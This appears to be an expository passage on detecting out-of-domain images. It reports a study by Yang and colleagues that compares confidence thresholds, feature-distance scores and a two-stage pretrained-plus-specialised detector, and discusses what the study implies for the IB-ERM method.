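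Yang and colleagues used ordinary networks without an added bottleneck, assuming that supervised training compresses in a similar way. They trained one network on pictures of colon tissue and set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures. It also accepted 53% of pictures from other domains on average, including 38% of handwritten digits. A pretrained image model that they had not trained on the tissue pictures accepted almost none. The tissue network had still kept some information about the domain. When they measured how far a picture's features lay from those of the training classes, instead of using the network's confidence, it accepted only 12.5% of pictures from other domains. They did not measure the lost information directly, and the study does not test IB-ERM.

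The result still matters for IB-ERM because the method aims to remove this kind of information. A classifier that ignores the landscape can recognise a cow on a beach, but its representation cannot show that the beach is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues address this problem with two representations. A pretrained model first rejects pictures from other domains, and the specialised network then looks for new classes within its own domain. Across ten datasets, one detector wrongly accepted 2.5% of out-of-domain pictures with this approach, down from 25.8%. The share of new classes it missed within the domain stayed at 64%, compared with 80% for the pretrained model alone.
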